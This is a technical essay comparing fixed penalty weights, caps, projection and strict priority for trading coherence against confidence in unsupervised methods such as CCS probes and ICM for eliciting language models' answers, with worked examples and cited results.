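# Fixed penalty weights versus constrained optimization for balancing coherence and confidence losses

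## The two losses and why they pull against each other

Developers use unsupervised methods to draw answers out of language models where human labels are missing or unreliable, for instance on questions that people cannot check. Instead of labels, these methods rely on properties that correct answers should have, and two are common. The answers should obey the rules of logic and probability, so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and they should be confident. A coherence loss, or incoherence, is zero when a set of stated probabilities obeys the rules of probability and grows the further they depart from those rules. A confidence loss, or indecision, is zero when the answers are fully confident and grows as they become less certain. Training is meant to lower both losses, and developers have to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

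Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy. A common test is the negation check, which *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies to forecasts. For example, one question is whether any person kept in cryopreservation for more than a year will be revived before 2200, and its partner is whether no such person will be. If f is the model's stated probability, the violation is |f(q₁) + f(q₂) − 1|. A model that answers 50% to everything has zero violation on every such pair, even though its answers carry no information.

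Something close to this happens in practice. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) asked four small models whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and separately whether its negation does. They counted a violation when the two probabilities summed to more than 1. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average violation on 204 logic problems, 0.025, but it reached a definite verdict on only 7.4% of them. TinyLlama-1.1B reached a verdict on 79.4% but had a violation on every problem. Allowing sums below 1 suits this task, since a conclusion may neither follow from the premises nor contradict them, and low probabilities on both questions are then correct. For a plain yes-or-no question, a sum below 1 is just as much an error as a sum above it.

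### Contrast pairs, probes and the CCS losses

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method that pairs the two losses, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS looks for answers in a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The experimenter takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", to form a contrast pair. The experimenter then records the model's activations on both texts and subtracts the average for all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations, and likewise for "No", so that the presence of either word no longer tells the two groups apart.

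A probe then turns activations into probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that sits on top of a larger model. In CCS it takes a weighted sum of the activations φ(x), adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Write p⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ for the probability that the "No" version is true. The language model itself stays as it was. Training adjusts only θ and b, to lower the average over all pairs of two terms:

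coherence loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

After training, the probability of "Yes" is the average of the two readings, ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), and the method answers "Yes" if this exceeds 0.5.

A few values show how the terms behave. These and the other small worked examples are original calculations unless they name a source.

| Probe output (p⁺, p⁻) | Coherence loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
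|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each loss on its own has a useless minimum. A probe with θ and b both at zero outputs 0.5 for every text, so its coherence loss is zero. A probe with a very large negative b outputs almost 0 for every text, including both a statement and its negation, so its confidence loss is almost zero. Adding the losses rules out both solutions, because the sum is zero only when (p⁺, p⁻) is (1, 0) or (0, 1). Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. That interpretation depends on the coherence term, since min(p⁺, p⁻)² is also zero when both probabilities are zero.

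The confidence loss does more than block the answer of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss at a time, over five data sets where full CCS reaches 87% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and 60% to 70% with the coherence loss alone. The probe could not collapse to rejecting everything under the confidence loss, because it has no constant b and the activations have an average of zero. They also tried to rule out the all-0.5 solution by other means, such as fixing the length of θ, but accuracy with the coherence loss alone was still between 58% and 77%.

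Schouten and Bloem explain this geometrically. Along some directions the activations hardly vary, so every probability is near 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1, which makes coherence easy to achieve. The confidence loss pushes the probe toward directions where the activations vary a lot, and where a sum close to 1 is less likely to occur by accident. They conclude that coherence should be measured relative to how far the activations spread. This matters for balancing the two losses because a low coherence loss cannot be interpreted without knowing how confident the probe's answers were.

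### A weight of 1

Burns and colleagues added their two losses, which amounts to a fixed penalty weight of 1. A fixed penalty weight is a constant, chosen before training, that multiplies one loss before it is added to the other. They tested six models, including T5 and GPT-J, on ten data sets covering sentiment, topic classification, inference and question answering. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting, in which the experimenters ask the model directly and shift its answers until both options come out equally often. Both averages exclude T0, because its training had included nine of the ten data sets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

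The result showed that the two losses together could pick out something useful, but not that equal weighting was a good choice. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, described CCS as a compromise between two quantities measured along the direction θ, the distance between the two members of a pair and the distance of their midpoint from zero. A wide gap allows confident answers, and a centred midpoint makes the answers coherent. They built a loss from these two quantities with an explicit weight between them. A weight that imitated CCS gave 71.8% accuracy on average, close to CCS's own 71%, and a different weight gave 75.6%. However, they found the better weight by a search that used labels, so the gain was not available to anyone working without labels.

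Equal weighting is still common. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) uses the same unweighted sum on newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which has the same two-part structure with an explicit weight. ICM searches for a set of true-or-false labels for a whole data set that maximizes α·P − I. P is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to each label after seeing all the others, so it is high when the model is confident in every label. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "true". A label can't be 50%, but P still has a useless maximum, because giving every item the same label makes each label easy to predict.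 The I term is meant to prevent this. Wen and colleagues report that maximizing the weighted score still left many contradictions, and they added a separate step that repairs contradictory pairs during the search.

### When the losses conflict

When the probe can tell the two statements in a pair apart, the two losses do not conflict. The output (1, 0) brings both to zero, so any positive weight gives the same result. Zero loss does not guarantee that the answer is true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss equally well.

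The conflict appears with pairs that the probe cannot separate. The probe uses the same θ and b for every pair in the data set. As Fry and colleagues point out, the final answer depends only on θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻), the gap between the two versions along the direction θ. If the two versions of a question hardly differ along that direction, p⁺ and p⁻ are nearly equal whatever the value of b. This can happen because fitting the other pairs has turned θ in a different direction, or because the answer is unclear and the model's activations contain little that distinguishes "Yes" from "No".

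Trained CCS probes show this pattern. In *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, Roger (2023) found that they often rated the "Yes" and "No" versions of questions outside the training set as both true or both false. The total loss on such questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the best a probe that ignores its input can achieve.

Recent models also make errors with negation in their outputs. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of a statement and its negation and measured the probability that its reply would begin with "yes". The model rejected both members in 196 pairs, and it was no more coherent where it was more confident. When asked to state probabilities as numbers, it put both members on the same side of 50% in only 57 pairs. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for complementary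 statements added up to almost exactly 100%, so the problem varies by model and by method of questioning. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that when a question was negated after eight recent models had answered it correctly, the models repeated their answer in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might name Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

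These figures measure what models output, and activations can hold a distinction that the output loses. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, misleading prompts cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. The recent figures give reason to worry about inseparable pairs when using probes, but they do not measure how common such pairs are inside the network.

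The extreme case is easy to work out. Suppose the probe gives both members of a pair the same probability, p⁺ = p⁻ = p, and let w be the weight on the confidence loss. The total is

(2p − 1)² + w·p²

Its slope is 4(2p − 1) + 2wp, and setting this to zero gives

p = 2/(4 + w)

| Weight w | Best p | Coherence loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
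| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Roger had already noted the case w = 1, where a blind guess of 0.4 on every text gives a total loss of 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues regard the pull below 0.5 as a quirk of the CCS formula, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. They replaced the confidence loss with a symmetric one, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. A constant guess of 0.4 then gives the same total loss as a constant guess of 0.6. The two losses still conflict, and the probe may now break coherence by making p⁺ and p⁻ sum to either less or more than 1.

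None of these weights produces a more decisive answer. The method reports ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), which equals 0.5 whenever p⁺ and p⁻ are equal. Raising w from 1 to 4 lowers the confidence loss only by reducing both p⁺ and p⁻.

Partial separation behaves similarly. Suppose the two versions always lie 2 units apart before the sigmoid, and training can only shift b. The coherent output is (0.73, 0.27). With w = 1, the minimum moves to about (0.68, 0.22), which adds up to 0.90, but the reported probability of "Yes" stays at 0.73 to two decimals.

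The probe can only truly trade coherence for confidence by choosing between directions. Suppose one θ gives the output (0.6, 0.4) on a typical pair and another gives (0.9, 0.3). The first is perfectly coherent but leads to a hesitant answer of 0.6, while the second has a coherence loss of 0.04 but leads to an answer of 0.8. Their confidence losses are 0.16 and 0.09, so the weighted total is lower for (0.9, 0.3) once the confidence weight w exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. CCS uses a weight of 1, which is above this threshold, but nothing in the unlabelled data justifies that choice.

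### A general form

CCS checks one rule on two probabilities. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, generalize it to any set of related statements, with a loss of the form

incoherence + indecision

The incoherence of the stated probabilities q is their distance from the closest set of probabilities that a valid probability distribution could produce. It is zero exactly when q is already valid. This is a distance only in a loose sense, since the measure need not be the same in both directions.

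The CCS coherence loss is a special case of this distance. Hess and Levine show that if each probability contributes twice its squared change, the distance for a statement and its negation is exactly (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². The nearest valid pair's probability for "Yes" is ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), the average that CCS reports as its answer. For the pair (0.25, 0.25), the nearest valid pair is (0.5, 0.5). Each probability moves by 0.25, so the distance is 2 × 0.0625 + 2 × 0.0625 = 0.25, as in the table above.

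The same method works for rules that involve more statements. The probability of "warm and rainy" plus that of "cold and rainy" must equal the probability of "rainy". If a model gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, the first two add up to 0.6, which is 0.2 too low. Under plain squared distance, the nearest valid set spreads the correction evenly, giving about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.73, and the incoherence is 0.04/3, or about 0.013.

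One of Hess and Levine's proposed measures of indecision is entropy, the uncertainty of a probability distribution, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain answer. They compute it after the correction, on the nearest valid probabilities. Where several distributions fit those probabilities, they take the one with the highest entropy. In the inseparable case, where p⁺ = p⁻ = p, the nearest valid pair is (0.5, 0.5) for every p, so the entropy is always 1 bit. Denying both versions no longer reduces the indecision loss, and the total loss is lowest at p = 0.5 at any weight. The choice between two directions still involves a trade-off, because the answers 0.6 and 0.8 have entropies of 0.97 and 0.72 bits. So only part of the conflict in CCS comes from measuring confidence on uncorrected probabilities.

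Hess and Levine also argue that a separate term for indecision may sometimes be unnecessary. They replace squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. Then they suppose that the probe aims at probabilities p and 1 − p, but that independent random noise with variance S² disturbs its two scores before the sigmoid. The expected incoherence comes to approximately

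S²·p(1 − p)/2

This is 0.125·S² at p = 0.5 and 0.045·S² at p = 0.9, so committed answers have lower expected incoherence even though the formula contains no confidence loss. This happens because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1, so the same noise changes a committed probability less. The effect therefore does not depend on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under the same assumptions, the squared loss of CCS is about 2S²·p²(1 − p)² in expectation, which falls even faster, to 0.016·S² at p = 0.9.

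Relying on this in training would be risky. The argument assumes that the noise S is fixed, but training can shrink S by shrinking θ, which ends with the probe outputting 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem's poor results with the squared coherence loss alone suggest that the built-in reward is too weak to replace a confidence loss, at least in that form.

### Frontier, weight and threshold

A graph with the confidence loss on the horizontal axis and the coherence loss on the vertical axis shows the trade-off for the inseparable pair. Each value of p gives one point. At p = 0.5 the point is (0.25, 0). As p falls, the point moves left and up, through (0.16, 0.04) at p = 0.4 and (0.0625, 0.25) at p = 0.25, until it reaches (0, 1) at p = 0. The curve bends toward the origin, where both losses are zero, but does not reach it.

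This curve is a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither loss can fall unless the other rises. Values of p above 0.5 lie off it. For example, p = 0.6 gives the same coherence loss as p = 0.4 (0.04) but a higher confidence loss (0.36 instead of 0.16), so there is no reason to choose it. Choosing a balance between the losses means choosing one point on the frontier as the operating point, where the trained model will be used.

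A weighted sum, or linear scalarization, adds the losses with fixed weights and picks the point with the smallest total. The weights set how large a decrease in one loss offsets a given increase in the other. On the graph, outcomes with the same total lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and w sets how steep the line is. The minimum is the last point on the curve that the line touches as it moves toward the corner. This point is at p = 0.4 when w = 1 and at p = 0.25 when w = 4.

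A threshold chooses a point on the curve by capping one loss at a tolerated level and minimizing the other within that limit. When the cap is on incoherence, the level is written ε. On the graph, the cap is a horizontal line at height ε, and the solution is the leftmost point of the curve on or below that line. With ε = 0.04, the solution is p = 0.4, the same point that a weight of 1 gives. With ε = 0.01, it is p = 0.45, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.44.

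On this curve, every cap between 0 and 1 has a matching weight, so the two methods can reach the same points. On a frontier of a different shape, some points may be unreachable with any weight. The methods also differ in what the user must know in advance. A user can set ε = 0.01 by deciding that the probabilities of this pair may miss a sum of 1 by at most 0.1, but must already know the curve to see that a weight of 0.44 gives the same result.

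## Writing the problem down: a weight, a threshold or coherence by construction

Weights and thresholds are two of several ways to turn the trade-off into a precise problem, and the choice of formulation can change the answers. Here C is the average incoherence over all questions, D the average indecision, and H the average entropy of the reported answers. The table lists five formulations. Its last column applies each one to the earlier choice between two probe directions, one giving (0.6, 0.4) on a typical pair and the other (0.9, 0.3).

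| Formulation | What it means | When it selects (0.9, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize C + w·D | Trade one loss for the other at a fixed rate | If w is above 4/7 |
| Minimize D subject to C ≤ ε | Be as decisive as a tolerated level of incoherence allows | If ε is at least 0.04 |
| Minimize C subject to H ≤ h | Be as coherent as possible with at most h bits of uncertainty | If h is at least 0.72 and below 0.97 |
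| Minimize D with C = 0 by construction | Rule out incoherence in advance and tune only confidence | Always, after correcting it to (0.8, 0.2) |
| Minimize D among the minimizers of C | Give coherence absolute priority | Never |

A threshold is easier to interpret than a weight because it has the units of the quantity it limits. It can also be impossible to meet. If h is 0.5, neither direction qualifies, so the user learns that both have too little confidence, whereas a weighted sum would still select one of them.

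A weighted sum of the two losses is a single loss that ordinary training code can minimize, while a cap on one of them usually needs an algorithm that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training.

### Requirement or preference

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) recommend in *Position* that one first decide whether a quantity is a requirement or a preference. A requirement has a meaningful threshold, and a model that misses it is unacceptable however well it performs otherwise. They argue that requirements call for constraints, because a weighted sum lets a gain elsewhere make up for a violation. For example, with the CCS losses and w = 1, the output (0.55, 0) has a lower total loss than (0.5, 0.5), 0.20 compared with 0.25, even though its probabilities sum to 0.55 instead of 1.

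Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties suit soft preferences, such as regularization, which discourages large parameter values without setting a limit on them. They say the same of proxies that have no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem justifies. They also grant that penalties are easier to use and that moderate tuning often gives adequate results.

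Whether coherence is a requirement depends on the use. Hess and Levine mention a market maker, who needs coherence because quoting incoherent prices loses money for certain. Suppose the prices follow the pair (0.25, 0.25), so that a ticket paying 1 if a statement is true costs 0.25, and so does a ticket paying 1 if it is false. A customer who buys both pays 0.5 and is sure to collect 1. In CCS, coherence is mainly a clue to which direction in the activations represents truth, so it is a proxy, and a penalty is easier to defend.

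Confidence should rarely be required on every question, because some questions have no settled answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompting and probing methods on data sets that included such questions, and the methods were often overconfident on normative ones, which concern what is right or good. A hard constraint requiring confidence would make them more overconfident.

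When people will act on the probabilities, these considerations favour minimizing D subject to C ≤ ε. Minimizing C subject to H ≤ h makes more sense when the output has to be a decision, such as a label for training another model.

### Building coherence in

Ramirez and colleagues also advise using the structure of a constraint where possible, so that every model considered satisfies it from the start. For a statement and its negation this is cheap. A probe can compute p⁺ and set p⁻ = 1 − p⁺. To treat the two versions alike, it can use only the gap between them:

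p⁺ = σ(½θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻))

Swapping the two versions changes the sign inside σ, which turns p⁺ into 1 − p⁺. With discrete answers, the equivalent is to choose exactly one option from each mutually exclusive set, as Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*.

The alternative is projection, which lets the model state any probabilities and then replaces them with the nearest valid set. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues that strongly supports projection. It covers proper scoring rules, which are penalties that forecasters minimize on average by stating the probabilities they believe. If the measure of distance matches the scoring rule, the projected forecast scores better than the incoherent one whatever the outcome, by at least the amount of the incoherence.

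For example, the valid pair nearest to the output (0.9, 0.3) is (0.8, 0.2). Under squared error, if the statement is true, the original pair has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and the projected pair has 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the statement is false, the penalties are 1.30 and 1.28. In both cases, projection lowers the penalty by 0.02, which is the squared distance between the pairs.

Projection also works for rules that are inequalities. For the statements "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", the sum of the first two probabilities minus the third can be at most 1. A model that gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 exceeds this limit by 0.2. Under squared distance, the nearest valid set is about 0.83, 0.73 and 0.57. The calculation gets harder with more statements, since n unrelated statements have 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. Projection also needs probabilities for all the related statements whenever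 the model is used, even if a user asks only one question.

Since the projected forecast is never worse, there is little reason to report incoherent probabilities when projection is feasible. During training, however, projection makes an output of (0.9, 0.3) indistinguishable from one of (0.8, 0.2), even though the mismatch in the first may have been a sign that the direction represents something other than truth. With projection, C in the gap formula is zero for every θ, so directions differ only in their confidence loss.

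The confidence loss also keeps falling as θ is scaled up. A score of 0.1 before the sigmoid gives an answer of 0.52, but multiplying θ by 50 raises the score to 5 and the answer to 0.99 without adding any information about the question. The user therefore has to limit the length of θ or the entropy of the answers. With such a limit, the approach may still work well, given how accurate Schouten and Bloem's probes were with the confidence loss alone.

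### Strict priority

Lexicographic optimization ranks the losses by importance. It finds all the solutions that minimize the first loss and uses the second only to choose among them. With coherence ranked first, this suits a user who would accept no increase in incoherence for any gain in confidence.

For a CCS probe, strict priority for coherence usually produces a useless result. The probabilities of a pair add up to 1 only if the two scores before the sigmoid cancel:

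θ·(φ⁺ + φ⁻) + 2b = 0

Each pair contributes one such equation. If there are more pairs than probe parameters, and the activations have no special pattern, the only solution is to set θ and b to zero. The probe then outputs 50% for every text, and minimizing the confidence loss cannot change that. A cap of ε = 0 has the same effect. Minimizing the confidence loss first does not help, because it favours a probe that rejects every text.

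In deep learning, lexicographic methods therefore tend to include a tolerance. *Text2Data* (2024), a method for generating data from text descriptions, trains a model on unlabelled data and then fine-tunes it on labelled data under a limit on a constraint loss. While that loss is above the limit, the updates mainly lower it, and reduce the other loss only as far as this doesn't interfere. With a tolerance, a lexicographic method solves much the same problem as minimizing D subject to C ≤ ε.

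Strict priority works better for discrete labels. If a data set contains 1,000 pairs of opposite claims, and exactly one claim in each pair must be true, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the data without a contradiction. Even with perfect consistency required, a second criterion can still be used to choose among these labelings.

### Averages, single questions and exact targets

A constraint can apply to an average or to each question. If cᵢ is the incoherence on question i and there are N questions, the two versions are

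average cap: (c₁ + … + c_N)/N ≤ ε

cap on every question: cᵢ ≤ ε for each i

A model can meet a cap on average incoherence while being badly incoherent on a few questions. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) describes the same problem in ordinary classification. One mistake among m training examples adds only 1/m to the average error, so a model can get an example wrong and still keep its average error below any threshold larger than 1/m.

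*Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a limit on the loss of every training example. In tests on image classification, age estimation and training language models from preferences, this improved results on the worst examples compared with minimizing the average loss, and average performance fell only slightly.

Per-question limits suit coherence better than confidence. A probe can always satisfy a cap on the incoherence of every pair, if necessary by answering 50%. But a cap on the entropy of every answer may be impossible to satisfy, because a pair that the probe cannot separate always has an entropy of 1 bit, so any lower cap rules out every probe. A cap on average entropy lets some answers stay uncertain.

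A cap on entropy, such as H ≤ 0.72, allows more confident outputs, while an exact target of H = 0.72 rules them out. When the losses conflict, the two usually give the same result, because minimizing incoherence raises entropy until it reaches the cap. They differ when the probe can separate every pair. The output (1, 0) then satisfies the cap with no loss of either kind, but the exact target would force the probe to be less confident on questions it could answer. An exact target makes sense only if extra confidence would be harmful in itself. A cap is enough for incoherence, where less is always better.

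### ICM as a worked case

ICM starts from a fixed weight, but Wen and colleagues had to supplement it. They tested ICM on three main tasks. In GSM8K the model judges solutions to school maths problems, in TruthfulQA it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and in Alpaca it judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The score of a set of labels is

U = α·P − I

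where P is the predictability of the labels and I the number of contradictions. The formula for I runs over every ordered pair of items, so taken literally it counts each clash twice.

Labels can be highly predictable from one another and still be improbable as a whole. Qiu and colleagues compare P with the joint probability of all the labels, whose logarithm they call "coherence", a different sense from the one used here. Joint probability includes the probability of the first label on its own, then that of the second given the first, and so on, whereas P conditions every label on all the others. In one of their examples, people who put mayonnaise on burgers always put it on fries too, and this combination has a probability of 0.3. Each answer makes the other certain, so P is zero, its highest possible value, and would still be zero if the combination had a probability of 0.01. Labelling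 every item "true" scores well for a similar reason.

#### The search and the repair step

Checking every possible set of labels is infeasible, so ICM builds one up gradually. It begins with a few items, typically eight, and gives them random labels. Starting with random labels on the whole data set often trapped the search in a poor solution, and starting with none left the model without enough context to understand the task. Each later step then works as follows:

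1. Pick an item, with a strong preference for unlabelled items that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the other labels.
3. Repair contradictions.
4. Compute the change Δ in U. Keep the new labels if U has risen. If it has fallen, keep them with probability exp(Δ/T).

The search becomes more selective over time because the temperature T falls. At step n, T is 10/(1 + 0.99·ln n), with a minimum of 0.01 that no realistic search would reach.

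The repair takes two items with contradictory labels, tries every combination of labels that the rule allows, and selects the one with the highest U. It can revise old labels as well as new ones. Without the repair, the search could reject a correct label just because it contradicted earlier, wrong ones.

The weight may be another reason why maximizing U left many contradictions. P is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and halving a probability lowers P by 0.69 nats. At α = 50, one counted contradiction lowers U as much as losing 1/50 = 0.02 nats of predictability, or 0.04 nats if each clash counts twice. Suppose two solutions to a maths problem have different final answers, and the model gives each a 60% probability of being correct. Changing one label from "true" to "false" lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.4, which lowers P by 0.41 nats and U by about 20 points. Removing the contradiction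 adds at most 2 points. If the other labels' scores stay the same, changing the label raises U only when the model's probability for the original label is below about 51%.

The penalty is just as weak against giving every item the same label. In a data set of pairs of opposite claims, this creates one clash per pair, for a penalty of 0.02 nats per item. Using the same label everywhere therefore improves the objective if it raises the probability of a typical label from 0.90 to 0.92.

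The repair step improves the search, but it does not turn the penalty into a strict constraint. In the published pseudocode, a repaired pair replaces the old one only if U rises, so contradictions can remain where the model assigns high probability to both labels.

#### How Wen and colleagues set α

Wen and colleagues always started with α = 50. They found that a large α usually gave better labels but could make the search reject too many of them. In that case they lowered α to 20 or 30, judging only by the speed of the search on the training data. They used no validation data, so the method still needed no labelled data.

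The effect on speed can be calculated from P, which is a sum. Adding a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers P by 0.105 nats unless it makes the other labels more predictable. The table shows the drop in U, in points, and the chance of keeping such a label at step 1,000, where T is about 1.28, if the other labels' scores stay the same.

| α | Value of one counted contradiction | Cost of the new label | Chance of keeping it |
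|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 nats | 5.3 points | 1.6% |
| 30 | 0.033 nats | 3.2 points | 8.4% |
| 20 | 0.05 nats | 2.1 points | 19% |

Lowering α from 50 to 20 makes the search about twelve times as likely to keep this label. It also gives each contradiction two and a half times as much weight relative to predictability, although nobody had decided that contradictions mattered more. Raising the temperature by a factor of 2.5 would have made the search just as likely to keep the label without changing that weight. In ICM, α controls both the trade-off and the pace of the search, and Wen and colleagues tuned it for the pace.

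#### Results

Training the model on its own ICM labels worked nearly as well as training it on correct labels, and better than training it on crowdsourced ones. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B version for the other tasks. For CCS, they reported the best accuracy over all layers of the network and both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the probe's output.

| Task | ICM | Training on human-provided labels | CCS |
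|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced labels) | 53.0% |

The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks because its consistency rule relies on the correct labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The rule requires two answers to a question to receive the same label if both are right or both are wrong. Once the model correctly labels one answer as wrong, the rule determines which of the others are wrong.

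There are also tasks ICM cannot do. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM's accuracy was no better than chance, because nothing in U reflects that private preference. A high U means only that the labels fit some concept the model already has. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, all the prompting and probing methods did worse when the data contained a prominent feature unrelated to truth.

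Wen and colleagues tested what consistency contributes by running ICM without it. The search almost always collapsed to the same label for every item on Alpaca but rarely did on TruthfulQA, where the results were therefore only moderately worse. They add that removing consistency often left the best achievable accuracy unchanged but made results more variable, because more runs collapsed. By the test of Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, consistency therefore looks like a requirement, because it mainly rules out a useless solution that a small improvement in predictability should not make acceptable.

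#### Consistency without a weight

The version of ICM that Wen and colleagues designed for large data sets has no α. It divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. It then keeps the label the model is most confident about in each group of logically connected items and changes the other labels to agree with it.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested a similar approach. For each maths problem, they labelled the model's highest-rated solution true, along with any others that had the same final answer, and labelled the rest false. If the model rated no solution more likely true than false, they labelled them all false. They then used these labels as examples in the next round of predictions. Across the data sets, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones.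 With fine-tuning, it closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. These figures are for training sets of about 2,000 items; with about 30,000, correct labels had a clear advantage.

The comparison with ICM is less certain. Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's accuracies from the original paper because they could not reproduce them. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. So there is good evidence that enforcing consistency directly works on these tasks, but not that it beats a weighted search that works properly.

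Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had more success with the weighted score. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, they used ICM to infer how particular groups would answer survey questions or which responses they would prefer, keeping α at 50 for all six models and four data sets. Feng also co-wrote the original ICM paper. With Llama 3.1 70B, examples labelled by ICM gave slightly higher accuracy than correctly labelled examples: 71.7% compared with 71.2% on a survey covering several countries, and 81.9% compared with 81.0% on a survey of American political groups. They warn that very different tasks may need new settings.

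Mahbub and colleagues also combined the weighted score with hard constraints. For three countries where ICM did poorly, they collected four human labels per country on the questions where the model was least certain, then ran the search again with those labels fixed. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 percentage points. The labels became less predictable because the search could no longer choose all of them freely, so the original labels had scored higher despite being less accurate.

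## What a fixed weight can and cannot reach

Every cap has a matching weight on the inseparable pair, but on some other frontiers there are caps that no weight matches. Whether a weight can reach a given point depends on the frontier's shape, which the user rarely knows in advance.

### The supporting line

On the graph of incoherence C against indecision D, each setting of the probe's parameters gives one point, and together these points form the attainable set. Minimizing the weighted sum slides a line of slope −w as far toward the origin as it can go while still touching this set. If it touches at (D*, C*), every attainable outcome satisfies

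C + w·D ≥ C* + w·D*

so the whole set lies on or above the line. This is a supporting line. The argument also works in reverse. If a line of slope −w passes through a point and the whole set lies on or above it, no outcome has a lower total at weight w, so the point is a minimizer. Positive weights can therefore reach exactly those points that have a supporting line sloping down to the right.

A point has no such line if the straight segment between two attainable outcomes, A and B, passes below it. The total changes at a constant rate along the segment, so it is lowest at one of the ends. At any weight, either A or B therefore has a lower total than the point.

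Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explained geometrically why weighted sums cover the whole frontier only when it is convex, or bends toward the origin. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) set out the corresponding theorems in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*. With positive weights, a minimizer always lies on the frontier, but only convexity guarantees that each frontier point minimizes some weighted sum. Thresholds can reach every frontier point without convexity. If a frontier point has incoherence C*, it solves the capped problem with ε = C*. Any allowed outcome with lower indecision would be better on one loss and no worse on the other, so the point could not have been on the frontier.

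A weighted minimum always solves some capped problem. If training with weight w reaches the minimum and ends with an incoherence of 0.03, no other outcome with incoherence of 0.03 or less can have lower indecision, because its weighted total would be lower too. Hugh Everett made this point in 1963 in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, calling multipliers "fail-safe" because any solution found with them is a true one. However, the solution may not be for the cap the user had in mind.

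### The multiplier as the matching weight

In convex problems the matching weight comes from the Lagrange multiplier, as Ramirez and colleagues prove. To minimize D subject to C ≤ ε, one forms the expression

D + λ(C − ε)

Here λ multiplies the coherence loss, whereas w multiplies the confidence loss, so the matching weight is w = 1/λ.

For the inseparable pair, D = p² and C = (2p − 1)², so the frontier is C = (1 − 2√D)². Its slope is −2(1 − 2p)/p, which flattens as D grows, so the curve is convex. A cap of 0.04 on C selects p = 0.4, where the slope is −1, which confirms that the matching weight is 1.

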